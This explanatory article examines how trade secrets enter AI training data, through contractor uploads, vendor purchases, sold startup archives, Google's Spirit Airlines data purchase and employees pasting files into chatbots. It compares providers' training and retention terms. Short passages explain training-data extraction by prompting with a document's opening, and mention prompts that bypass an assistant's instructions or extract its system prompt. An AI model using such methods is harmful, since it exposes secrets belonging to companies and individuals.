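# Trade secrets in AI training data and the security risks of employee-sourced data

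## What a trade secret is and how a model can come to hold one

A trade secret is information that has value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Recipes, manufacturing procedures, source code and customer lists can all qualify. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, now look for records of real work to train on, such as documents, code, chat histories and recordings of people using their computers. Some of those records come from current or former employees and contractors, who do not always have the right to share them.

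In an invented example, a data vendor, meaning a company that recruits people or buys records to produce training and test data for AI developers, pays a former process engineer at a coating company for samples of past work. The engineer submits a 12-page procedure for curing an industrial coating, with a spreadsheet of process settings. The coating company could lose an advantage it spent years building. The engineer may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and the vendor and the developer may have had reason to suspect this. Anyone who breaks into the vendor's storage gets the file. If a developer trains a model on the file, the model might also reveal the settings to a later customer who asks an innocent question about coatings.

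### What the law protects

WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, sets out three conditions for a trade secret that the great majority of countries apply. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people in the relevant line of business. It must have commercial value because it is secret. The holder must also take reasonable steps to keep it secret, such as using confidentiality agreements, passwords or restricted building access. What counts as reasonable depends on the size of the firm and the secret's value.

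The coating procedure can be a trade secret even if every chemical in it appears in a textbook, because a secret process for combining known chemicals can meet WIPO's conditions. Records of failed attempts can qualify too, because a competitor who learns what failed saves the cost of repeating it. If the engineer's spreadsheet lists the settings that made the coating blister, a rival might pay for those settings as readily as for the ones that worked.

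The form of the information hardly matters. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 18* covers methods, processes and procedures "whether tangible or intangible", on paper or in a computer. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, facts that an employee memorised on the job may also be trade secrets, but personal skills are not. So an engineer who left without any files and types out the procedure from memory may still be giving away the company's secret. The same engineer's knack for judging a coating by its sheen is a skill, which the engineer can take to another job. Both are know-how, practical knowledge of how to do something, and a buyer of work records will often find them mixed in one document.

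No office registers trade secrets, whereas a patent has a number and a public text that anyone can look up. The vendor therefore has no list to check the engineer's file against. A secret's owner does not have to prove that the information met the conditions until a dispute reaches court.

Copyright is a poor guide here because it protects original expression, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes in comparing the two, while trade-secret law protects the underlying information. If the vendor pays someone to rewrite the 12 pages, the new text may avoid copying the company's sentences, but it will still contain the same curing temperatures.

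Protection also has no fixed term. The Coca-Cola formula has stayed a trade secret for more than a century, but a formula loses that status as soon as someone publishes it. A company can share a procedure with partners who have agreed to keep it confidential and still keep its protection. Protection ends once people in the trade generally know the information, even if they know it because a competitor worked it out independently and published it.

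The owner also does not have a monopoly. A rival that finds the same curing cycle through its own experiments may use it. The law forbids misappropriation, which is acquiring, using or disclosing the secret by wrongful means. Whether an AI developer has done that depends on statutory tests of how it got the material and what it had reason to know.

### Where work records enter training

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In post-training, the developer trains it further on smaller, chosen examples and tasks. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as a primary driver of recent progress in models that reason through problems. A developer that has paid for a careful industrial procedure would most likely use it in post-training.

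The coating procedure could still enter the training data at either stage. In pretraining, it would be one of a great many documents. In post-training, it could become a demonstration that pairs a question about a blistered panel with the answer the engineer would give.

It could also provide a reinforcement-learning environment, a simulated workplace or task in which a model acts and learns from the score it receives. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in and around this trade for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Excel in which the model must build a pivot table from raw data. An automatic grader compares the result with a reference solution, and training then reinforces the approaches that scored well. Their interviewees described office work of this kind as a major growth area. Some environments are much larger than a single program. *EnterpriseBench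 Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer-support organisation, built by the data vendor Surge AI, with more than 2,500 entities and 23 tools for the model to use.

A training environment could simulate the coating factory, with the 12-page procedure on its shared drive. The task would ask for settings for a thicker panel, and the grader would check the reply against the engineer's spreadsheet. The secret would then be in both the files and the answer key, and the model would earn its score by arriving at the company's numbers. Barber and Denain report that developers also save successful attempts and use them as ordinary training examples. The model can therefore learn to imitate text that was originally background material in an environment.

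### Why developers want records of real work

Programmers have left a large public record of problems and fixes on forums such as Stack Overflow. According to The Living Library, many other jobs have no comparable record on the web. The public sees mostly the finished product. A conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026) described this as a difference between states and processes: a saved document records the finished work but leaves out the decisions that produced it. An agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, has to learn those decisions.

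*报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 科创板日报 about the trade in company archives, describes the records left by one small fault. An IT ticket records that an employee cannot log in to a website. Engineers discuss the cause in Slack, an email sets out the solution, and the code repository holds the change that fixed it. The fault was routine for the staff, but the four records together give an AI developer a complete example of how a problem was diagnosed and fixed, which no single record would provide.

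The missing knowledge can also be more mundane. Paul and Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters on a Meta tool that captures employees' mouse movements and clicks in certain applications. According to an internal memo, the company's models still handled some things badly, including dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

Much of what workers know is never written down, and some workers prefer not to share it. In a survey experiment described in *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) found that US workers hold back expertise once they understand that records of their work can train AI systems. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, which summarises a later draft, 41% of participants who watched a video about such training refused a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey data, versus 25% of the comparison group.

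Developers could tidy work records before training on them, but Li and colleagues warn that cleaned-up transcripts of success lose the failures, retries and recoveries that show which action made the difference. Trade-secret law may also protect those records as knowledge of what does not work, so owners may well be least willing to share the parts of an archive that are most useful for training.

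The clearest evidence that real records help comes from customer support. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes giving more than 5,000 support workers an assistant that had learned from the conversations of the most successful ones. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices gained the most. But the assistant was helping with the same kind of work it had learned from, and the evidence for general-purpose agents is weaker. Mehta and colleagues found that abilities learned in Corecraft carried over to tasks outside it, which supports the use of realistic simulations but does not show that building them requires a real company's files. Surge AI buys such files for its environments, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a news summary of the magazine's reporting. Yet no company had released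 tests comparing real-world data with alternatives such as paying experts to make up examples in an assigned setting, so for now developers buy archives, with whatever secrets they contain, without published evidence that the real data works better.

### Three places a secret can sit

The engineer's submission starts as a file in a stored dataset. The vendor and the developer each have a copy, and both may have backups. A leak at this stage is like any other data theft or accidental disclosure. Someone who copies the file has an exact copy of all 12 pages without using a model. A company can delete a file it has kept track of, but Ekelhart and colleagues point out that routine processing cuts documents into pieces, indexes them and caches them, until the company may no longer be able to list every copy.

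Training can also store the secret in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Memorization occurs when a model retains particular training examples, beyond the general patterns they share with others. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes exact memorization, where the model reproduces a passage word for word, from approximate memorization, where it changes the wording but keeps the content. Extraction means recovering training examples from a model by querying it. A common method is to supply the opening of a document and see whether the model continues with the rest.

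A secret held in the weights leaks through the model's answers, so the person asking needs access only to the model. The answers are less reliable than a stolen file. They might contain a fragment of the secret, or a plausible mixture of true and false settings, and an outsider may have no way of telling which. An approximate answer can still give the secret away, because the valuable part is the temperature, not the wording around it. The secret is also hard to remove, since nobody can delete it from the weights as they would delete a page from a file. Retraining from scratch is expensive, as Ekelhart and colleagues explain, and approximate removal methods can damage the model's other abilities and are hard to verify. A second model trained on the first one's output may also pick up the know-how, even though its developer never had the engineer's file.

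Finally, a secret can be in the text a model receives while answering. This text can include the user's question, documents fetched by the surrounding software, and the service operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. Suppose a developer never trains on the coating procedure but puts it in a library that a manufacturing assistant searches. The assistant can then quote the settings exactly, because the retrieved text contains them. The secret leaks if the software retrieves the procedure for someone who shouldn't see it, or if a cleverly worded request bypasses the assistant's instructions. Ropes & Gray cite *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, a 2025 US case, as a test of whether system prompts that an outsider extracts with such requests are trade secrets. Removing the procedure from the library prevents this kind of exposure in future answers.

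The service may log a conversation that contains the procedure, and the developer may later train a model on the logs. In an example from Ekelhart and colleagues, a rule that deletes logs after ninety days does little about a model that the developer tuned on those logs in the second week. A vendor or developer can truthfully report that it has deleted the engineer's file while the settings remain in a model.

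### Four kinds of harm

The coating company could lose the secrecy of its procedure. A single stray answer to one customer may not make the procedure generally known in the trade, so the company might still have a secret to defend. Publication would end that secrecy, and no court can make competitors forget what they have read. A widely used model raises a similar concern because it can give the same settings to anyone who asks.

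Liability can arise without a leak. In US law, acquiring a secret can be misappropriation if the recipient had reason to know that someone obtained it improperly, so a developer may be liable as soon as it receives the file. Under the U.S. Code, a court may award the owner its actual losses plus any unjust gains not counted in those losses, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court may award up to twice that amount in addition. The engineer can also be liable, and has far less money for lawyers.

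An attacker can profit from information that never becomes public. A competitor that steals the spreadsheet would prefer that no one else learn what it contains. Work archives also hold information that few people think of as trade secrets, such as passwords, the layout of a network or the name of the person who approves payments. These details help an intruder break in or commit fraud, whether or not they legally count as trade secrets.

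Dangerous know-how can spread even when no owner objects. The coating company could license its curing method to the developer, which would settle permission and payment. But if the method also helped someone build a weapon, the licence would not make a model that explains it any safer. Many closely guarded secrets are harmless, such as the soup recipe that WIPO gives as an example of what a small business might protect.

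## Work material bought from contractors, data vendors and closed companies

The engineer with the coating procedure is a small supplier. AI developers and data vendors also pay professionals to recreate past work from memory, and in 2026 Google agreed to buy hundreds of millions of messages from a bankrupt airline. These sellers differ widely in what they have a right to sell. Sometimes the person who uploads a file alone decides whether it is confidential. In the airline's case, a judge, the unions and a privacy ombudsman all had a say first.

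### Contractors who upload past work

In January 2026 the magazine WIRED reported that OpenAI and the data vendor Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real work from their past and current jobs. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which summarises WIRED's account, the companies wanted the actual documents, spreadsheets, presentations, images and code repositories, not descriptions of the work. Contractors had to pair each file with the original request, such as a manager's instruction, and the companies preferred complex tasks that had taken hours or days.

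A work file is far more useful to a developer when it comes with the request that prompted it. A developer that has both a finished spreadsheet and the manager's email asking for it can give a model the same instruction and compare the model's spreadsheet with the human one. The request may also contain secrets, since a manager who asks for a price comparison will often explain which product the company is about to launch.

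OpenAI wanted the tasks "so we can measure how well AI models perform on those tasks", according to the company document that WIRED saw. This is a narrower purpose than the training mentioned in Outlook Business's headline. In this kind of evaluation, the developer gives the model a task and scores the answer without changing the model's weights. A secret used only for evaluation stays in the stored files and in the model's input during the test. Developers have a reason to keep test material out of training, because training on it would make the model's score meaningless. But a reinforcement-learning environment can also be built from a request, some files and a reference answer, so a developer could later use the same task for training. Anyone judging what happened to a contractor's file needs a record of each use, because the purpose for which it was collected is weak evidence of how it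 was used later.

Only the contractor is paid for the file and consents to its use, even though a former employer may own it. The contractor is also responsible for checking it for sensitive material. OpenAI told contributors to remove or anonymise personal information, proprietary or confidential data, and unpublished material such as internal strategy, and it pointed them to a ChatGPT-based tool called "Superstar Scrubbing". Lawyers whom WIRED consulted warned that this process relies heavily on each contractor's judgement and can miss information that is sensitive only in context.

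OpenAI's two instructions are also hard to follow together, since it asked for real, complex work with everything confidential removed. The coating engineer could remove the company's name and any mention of customers or staff from the 12 pages in a few minutes. But the curing temperatures are confidential too, and without them the procedure would hardly be worth submitting.

WIRED has good evidence of what OpenAI asked for, because it comes from OpenAI's own instructions. WIRED does not identify a contractor who handed over a trade secret, though it would be surprising if none had. It also found it unclear what warranties or audits OpenAI and Handshake AI had in place, so an outsider can't tell whether anyone checked the files after the contractors cleaned them.

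### Vendors who offer to buy past work

Mercor, a San Francisco data vendor that investors have valued at $10 billion, appears to have come closer to buying old files outright. Gizmodo's *AI Training Data Giant Mercor Is Reportedly Looking to Buy the Work* summarises an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Mercor had asked people in several industries, including entertainment, whether they would sell material from previous jobs. Visual effects artists told the Journal that Mercor wanted physics scenes with camera, depth and motion-tracking data.

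A film's audience sees the finished shot, while the scene file contains the working parts from which the artists built it. Artists may still have copies of these files, but Gizmodo points out that much of this material likely belongs to their employers and that the people who made it have usually signed confidentiality agreements.

Mercor told the Journal that it "does not buy intellectual property", but its messages included the phrase "looking to purchase". Both could be true on a narrow reading, if Mercor pays for a copy of the files without taking ownership of the rights in them. That should give little reassurance to a buyer worried about trade secrets, because a company can wrongly acquire a secret without claiming to own it.

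The Journal's evidence concerns offers, and Gizmodo's summary does not describe a completed sale. The claim that such material reached a finished model comes from lawsuits. *USA* (Bindley, 2026), an extract from another Wall Street Journal article, reports that workers filed at least seven class actions against Mercor after a data breach. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that Mercor trained clients' models on materials that other companies may own. Its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. To succeed on this point, the plaintiffs would have to show that the material went into a client's model and that someone else owned it. Mercor strongly disputes the lawsuits and calls their claims speculative.

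The plaintiffs also say that Mercor monitored its contractors' computers and shared the results with clients. The breach allegedly exposed screenshots of those computers. If this is right, a vendor can collect another company's information without anyone choosing to submit it. For example, the monitoring software might capture a customer list while a contractor checks email from a day job between tasks, even if the contractor follows every instruction about uploads.

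Companies other than Mercor also seek to buy work material. *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes*, in Columbia Journalism Review, describes how a "data procurement worker" contacted a journalist about buying notes. Reporting notes can contain things that sources said in confidence, so the sources may have more to lose from such a sale than the seller or the seller's employer.

AI companies also make offers directly. In June 2026 Google invited some developers of popular Android apps to sell it copies of their code, including archived projects, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). Google told them the arrangement was non-exclusive and that they would keep all their intellectual property. Its email did not mention artificial intelligence, although a linked page did. The price is not public. Independent developers often own their code, so they are more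 likely than a studio's former artist to have the right to sell their work. But an archived project may be something the developer built for a client, and a promise that the developer keeps all rights does not protect that client.

In all these cases, the worker or developer who has the files gives the consent and receives the money. That person is also best placed to check, because they know which agreements cover the files, but they have a financial reason not to check carefully.

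### Experts who rebuild work from memory

A developer can avoid using other companies' files by paying people to do the work again. Mercor's main business is hiring people for this. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* (Conversations with Tyler) that the company hires the experts who teach the leading AI models. The interviewer had seen a Mercor advertisement offering a poet $150 an hour. *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of professionals work part-time for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta through Mercor. Its recruits include doctors, lawyers and social workers, who owe confidentiality to patients and clients as well as to employers.

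OpenAI's work with former bankers is the best-described case. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reported, from documents seen by Bloomberg, that more than 100 former investment bankers were helping to train the company's AI in a project code-named Mercury. They had worked at firms such as JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. For $150 an hour, they wrote prompts and built financial models, the spreadsheets bankers use to value companies and deals. According to The Decoder's summary of the same reporting, *Bloomberg*, outside vendors recruited the bankers, and each banker built one financial model a week.

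A banker who builds a spreadsheet from scratch for OpenAI can transfer a bank's know-how without copying any of its documents. The banker uses what they learned at the bank to decide which costs to forecast separately, how quickly savings should appear after a merger, and which totals to check before a senior colleague sees the file. Once OpenAI trains a model on the prompt and the finished spreadsheet, the model can learn those decisions.

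Most of what a banker types into a spreadsheet reflects ordinary professional skill, which the banker may use in any job. Some of it could be a former employer's pricing method or a client's profit margin remembered from a deal. Those details may be trade secrets, but they look the same as everything else in the finished spreadsheet.

Newly written tasks are harder to check than uploads. A document from a former employer may carry a letterhead, a confidentiality notice or an author's name in its properties, any of which can alert a reviewer. If the coating engineer instead writes a new task about a blistered panel and types the right curing temperature into the answer, the reviewer sees only a number. A coatings specialist might find it unusual but, with no original to compare it with, would not know whether it came from the company's secret procedure or from a textbook.

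The former employer can refuse to sell its records, but its former staff can still share what they know. Any confidentiality agreements it has with them help only if it finds out what they disclosed. Former staff can also choose to withhold information, as US workers did in the survey experiment by Cullen, Li and Li, but pay of $150 an hour is an incentive to share it.

Bloomberg's documents show who OpenAI was paying and for what. Hiring former bankers does not by itself suggest that anyone disclosed a bank's secrets. If someone did, the bank would struggle to prove it, because it would find no missing file or download record. For a developer, hiring former employees carries less risk than buying documents, but it also leaves the least evidence if a secret is disclosed.

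### Closed companies that sell their archives

A company that shuts down can sell its own records, and its authority to sell them is usually clearer than a former employee's. SimpleClosure, which handles the paperwork of closing startups, launched a service called Asset Hub in April 2026 to sell those startups' code, emails and Slack archives. Its chief executive, Dori Yona, said then that the company had processed nearly 100 deals in a year and recovered more than $1 million for founders, according to Futurism's *Whale Fall*. By October, Asset Hub had handled over 150 deals, and Yona said that 47% of the company's deals included code or data, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs*.

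SimpleClosure also expected to return more than $10 million to startups by the end of 2026. The April figures average about $10,000 a deal, so the newer sales would have to be much larger to meet that forecast. All the numbers come from SimpleClosure, which has an interest in an active market.

Keelan Miskell, a founder who closed a crypto startup, received roughly $25,000 for its code and expected about $15,000 more for workspace data held in Google, Slack, the note-taking program Notion and the design program Figma. The price of conversations depends on their quality. Nick Heiner, who leads work on training environments at Surge AI, said that a Slack archive full of varied, deep discussions can be more valuable than another company's entire set of messages, emails and calendars. Staff are also most likely to have mentioned a customer's plans or a supplier's prices in such discussions.

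The transcription and captioning company cielo24 sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and tickets from the task-tracking program Jira through SimpleClosure, according to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, an extract from a Forbes article. Its chief executive, Shanna Johnson, also had to get investors' consents in order as part of the shutdown. But cielo24 worked on its customers' recordings, and the tickets very probably refer to the contents of some of those recordings. The investors' consent does not cover those customers.

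When a closed startup's work material is sold, its managers approve the sale and the startup receives the proceeds. Former employees wrote most of the messages, but the sale does not require their agreement. The broker, SimpleClosure, is supposed to anonymise the material before finding a buyer, so the company that checks the material also earns money from selling it. The sales are private, and outsiders know little about them beyond what SimpleClosure and a few founders have told reporters.

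### Google's purchase of the Spirit Airlines archive

The largest known sale took place in a bankruptcy court, so its terms are much better documented. Spirit Airlines stopped flying in May 2026, and Google won an auction for the airline's business data in August with a $10 million bid. Bomey (2026) reported in *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* that Mercor was the next-highest bidder at $7.5 million, and that Google wanted the data to improve its products and AI models.

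The archive covered most of what an airline's office staff produce, including emails, calendars, chats, spreadsheets, audits, presentations and financial databases. It also contained software Spirit had developed and records of flight movements, maintenance tasks and fares, according to Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*. The deal excluded passenger profiles and frequent-flyer information from the start.

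Its size is less certain. A court filing in August put it at about 100 million emails and 500 million messages from Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program. SmarterArticles cites a November filing that put it at about 1.9 billion emails, 664 million Teams items, 91 million stored files and 30 million lines of code. Even on the lower August figures, Google was paying less than two cents a message. Checking each message for one second would take a person 19 years without a break, so software has to do nearly all the sorting in a sale of this size, regardless of the contract's terms.

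#### The objections

The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, the union for Spirit's cabin crew, objected within days of the auction that the sale would give Google access to confidential data (Hong, 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*). The pilots' union also objected. EPIC, a US privacy advocacy group, supported the flight attendants in a brief to the court in October, noting that the data included payroll, training, discipline and travel records as well as internal communications, some of them decades old.

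Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), two of EPIC's lawyers, argued in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* that the sale agreement had left the staff out, noting that its privacy terms referred only to consumers. Google replied that it would receive no personal information because an outside company would first de-identify the data, removing whatever links it to particular people. The dispute was therefore largely about how far to trust a process that had not yet happened.

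A consumer privacy ombudsman advised the court on the risks to customers. In October she credited Spirit and Google with "consequential steps" to protect consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*. She recommended approval from the standpoint of Spirit's 97 million customers. But she did not assess the risks to employees or third parties, as EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026) notes, and 121 members of Congress criticised the deal.

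#### The revised terms

Google and Spirit filed a revised agreement on November 9. According to Vasile's *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data* (2026), the sale no longer includes medical files, drug and alcohol test results, performance reviews, payroll information, or grievance and arbitration filings. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) also lists safety and disciplinary records and identification documents among the exclusions. Google still gets most of what it originally sought, including the emails and chats, the software code, and data on revenue and operations.

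An outside contractor removes identifying details and assesses the risk that someone could still recognise a passenger or an employee in the remaining data. The agreement also added an independent assessor, chosen in collaboration with the union, who must examine that assessment before the contractor can certify the data. Google may not try to identify anyone or build profiles of employees, and must keep the data secure and confidential.

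Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on November 17, finding that the de-identification procedures complied with data protection law. The union had agreed to drop its objection if the written order substantially matched the revised terms. As of November 18, the court had not issued that order, and no one had confirmed that the data had been transferred.

One critic of the safeguards, Arjun Bhatnagar, chief executive of the privacy startup Cloaked, told Smalley that each time someone copies, licenses or breaches a dataset like this, somebody finds a way to reconnect the details. Bhatnagar sells privacy services, but his point is reasonable, because Google's promise doesn't bind anyone who steals the data.

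The flight attendants won these terms because they had a union with lawyers and a court that had to hear them, which a typical startup's former staff don't have. *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Washington state bill that would prohibit employers from selling such records even after de-identifying them. Its sponsor, Mary Fosse, said that state law lets employers treat workers' messages like scrap metal.

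#### Secrets that belonged to Spirit's suppliers and customers

Nearly all of this argument was about people. An airline's correspondence also covers aircraft leases, repair contracts, fuel prices and purchased software, and some of that information is probably confidential to the airline's suppliers. De-identification doesn't remove it. If a contractor deletes a sales manager's name from an email about engine repairs, the email still shows what the repair firm charged and how it does the work.

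The processing may even preserve the information a competitor would most want. Airways Magazine describes a process meant to keep the remaining records linked, so that a developer could follow one task across several systems. Those links are valuable for training, but they can also leave a supplier's method intact, whereas scattered fragments would have revealed little.

At least one supplier, the software company Springshot, filed a limited objection to the sale, arguing that some of the data could be its intellectual property, according to Law360's *Spirit Data Sale To Google Draws Objection From Springshot*. The objection does not establish that the archive contained Springshot's secrets. Smalley, EconoTimes and Airways Magazine do not mention how the court dealt with the objection in their accounts of the approval. They list exclusions that protect employees and passengers, but none specific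 to suppliers' confidential material. Google's duty of confidentiality gives suppliers some protection while the data is in storage, but it is less clear what that duty means for a model that Google trains on the data and then offers to the public.

Springshot could object because a bankruptcy court gives notice of a proposed sale and hears complaints. If a startup sells its Slack archive privately, its suppliers may never find out. If the coating company closed, its managers could agree to sell the curing procedure, but they could not waive the rights of a resin manufacturer that had sent them a secret formula under a confidentiality agreement. A buyer would have to ask for those agreements separately and then find the formula among the emails.

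The table sets out who could have stopped each kind of transfer and who looks for confidential material before it goes ahead.

| Route | Who receives the money | Who could refuse | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors upload past work | The contractor | The contractor; the employer usually doesn't know | The contractor, using a scrubbing tool in OpenAI's case |
| Vendors or developers buy past work | The worker or app developer who has the files | The seller; an employer or client may not know | Chiefly the seller, who knows which agreements apply |
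| Experts rebuild work from memory | The expert, usually by the hour | The expert, by leaving things out | The expert; a reviewer has no original for comparison |
| Startups sell archives privately | The startup | Its managers and sometimes its investors; staff, suppliers and customers may not know | The broker, which anonymises the material |
| Spirit sells its archive in bankruptcy | Spirit's bankruptcy estate | Spirit and the court; unions and suppliers could object | An outside contractor and an independent assessor, both looking for personal information |

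## Company material that employees type into AI tools, and when it stops being secret

Employees also send company material to AI developers without being paid, usually because they want help with a task. Suppose a programmer at the coating company can't find a fault in the software that runs the curing oven. The programmer pastes the source file, with the curing temperatures in it, into a chatbot and asks what is wrong. The chatbot's provider now has the temperatures. The account the programmer used largely determines whether the provider may train on them, and it could also affect whether the company can still claim in court that the temperatures are secret.

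### What happens to a pasted file

An AI coding tool sends the programmer's file to the provider's servers, sometimes with material the programmer did not choose to paste. GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, may collect data including the code around the cursor, comments, file names and the structure of the repository, the store that holds a project's code. The web version of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, copies the whole repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*.

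The provider then stores the conversation, and other copies may accumulate. Claude Code keeps unencrypted transcripts of its sessions on the user's computer for 30 days by default. Many agents also keep memories, logs and summaries between sessions, so a file pasted once can reappear in a later task. Two practitioners at the law firm Venable make this point in Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026) and argue that most leakage happens through this kind of everyday use, not through training.

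OpenAI lets authorised staff and outside service providers see content from consumer accounts for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. OpenAI logs this access and asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review or use.

Finally, the developer may select the conversation for training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data. Those steps might remove the programmer's name but would leave the oven temperatures, which aren't personal information.

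A provider may never train on a conversation even though its terms permit it, so a paste into a tool is not evidence of training. If the coating company finds the paste in its network logs, it knows that the file left the company and which service received it. To find out whether a model learned from the file, the company would need the provider's records or a test of the model.

### What the terms allow

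Anthropic and GitHub have both changed their terms since 2025 so they can train on individual users' coding sessions. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code when used from those accounts. Existing users had until October 8, 2025 to decide whether to allow training, after which they had to choose before continuing. Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. The new terms applied only to new or resumed sessions, so a programmer who asked one more question in an old session would have brought that session under them.

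GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that, from April 24, 2026, the company would train on inputs, outputs, code snippets and their context from the Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opted out. GitHub does not train on private repositories "at rest" (in storage), but it may train on private code that Copilot processes while someone is working on it, which is when a secret is most likely to be on the screen. GitHub also excludes repositories that belong to enterprise customers. This should protect such a company's code when a programmer opens its repository with a personal plan, but not when the programmer has copied the code into a personal repository.

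OpenAI turns training on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts, but users can turn it off with a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes the setting's limits. Codex, the company's coding agent, has a separate setting for extra context from the user's coding environment, and opting out in ChatGPT does not change it. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. It may also train on sessions in a special-access programme for sensitive security work, even when the general setting is off.

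Anthropic also makes an exception for conversations that its systems flag for safety review, which it may use to train models for its safeguards team, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. It does not train on the raw content of documents that Claude reads through a connection to a service such as Google Drive, but it may train on the same text if the user copies it into the chat.

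People who share Gmail or Docs content with the Gemini chatbot through a personal account may be giving Google training material, according to Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*. A setting called Keep Activity controls whether Google uses Gemini chats to improve its AI. When it is off, Google still uses the chats to answer the user and to protect its services, with some help from human reviewers. Google keeps chats seen by reviewers for up to three years, even if the user deletes the activity, according to its privacy page as quoted by the technology site Notebookcheck. An employee who shares a trade secret by mistake and deletes the chat an hour later may therefore not delete every copy.

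Business accounts have much stricter terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub do not train on data from these accounts by default, though OpenAI and Anthropic customers can choose to share it. *Does Google Gemini train on your data?*, from the compliance guide BAA Atlas, reports that Google does not use business customers' prompts to train models outside the customer's own organisation, and that its staff do not read them. This is a third party's summary, so a company should check its own contract.

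The table compares the main terms as they stood in late 2026.

| Provider | Training on personal accounts | Retention on personal accounts | Training on business accounts | Retention on business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | On by default; users can opt out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Off by default | Until the user deletes the chat; Enterprise owners can set a limit of 90 days or more |
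| Anthropic (Claude) | Depends on a setting the user chooses at sign-up | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Off unless the customer opts in | 30 days for the programming interface; saved chats stay until the user deletes them |
| Google (Gemini) | On by default; users can opt out | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep Activity off; up to three years for reviewed chats | Off outside the customer's organisation | The customer's administrator can set the period |
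| GitHub (Copilot) | On by default since April 2026; users can opt out | The announcement gives no period | Off | The announcement gives no period |

How long a provider keeps conversations matters even if it doesn't train on them, because anyone who breaks into its systems or obtains a court order can get only what it has kept. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company may keep business conversations for up to two years if its systems flag them as breaking its rules, and conversations that users send as feedback for five years.

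Some customers can arrange for Anthropic to keep nothing after it answers, but not always with its strongest models. In September 2026, Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the company was backing down after business customers objected. Under the terms that followed, set out in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company still keeps prompts and answers from models such as Claude Fable 5.2 for at least 30 days by default. Eligible customers can avoid this for their own internal applications, but only until Anthropic introduces a system that lets customers hold the monitoring data themselves.

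An employee with a business account can still choose to share files with the AI company. Claude Code sometimes asks whether Anthropic may look at a session to improve the product. If the user agrees, the software removes recognisable access keys from the session transcript and uploads it with the source code unchanged. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for up to six months and does not train on them. An organisation can switch the request off.

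### How often employees do this

About four in ten employees say they have entered sensitive workplace information into AI tools without their employer's permission. Bloomberg Government takes this figure from surveys reported by the magazine *Security Management*, and gives no sample size or method. The figure suggests that the practice is common, but it is a poor guide to how many trade secrets are leaving companies, because one employee may count a colleague's phone number as sensitive while another counts only source code. It also doesn't distinguish people who did this once from those who do it daily, or personal accounts from business ones.

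The people who quote such figures often have something to sell. The Venable practitioners, for example, work in intellectual property, and one of their three main recommendations is to consult experienced counsel early. A company would learn more about its own exposure by counting uploads from its computers to AI services and inspecting a sample.

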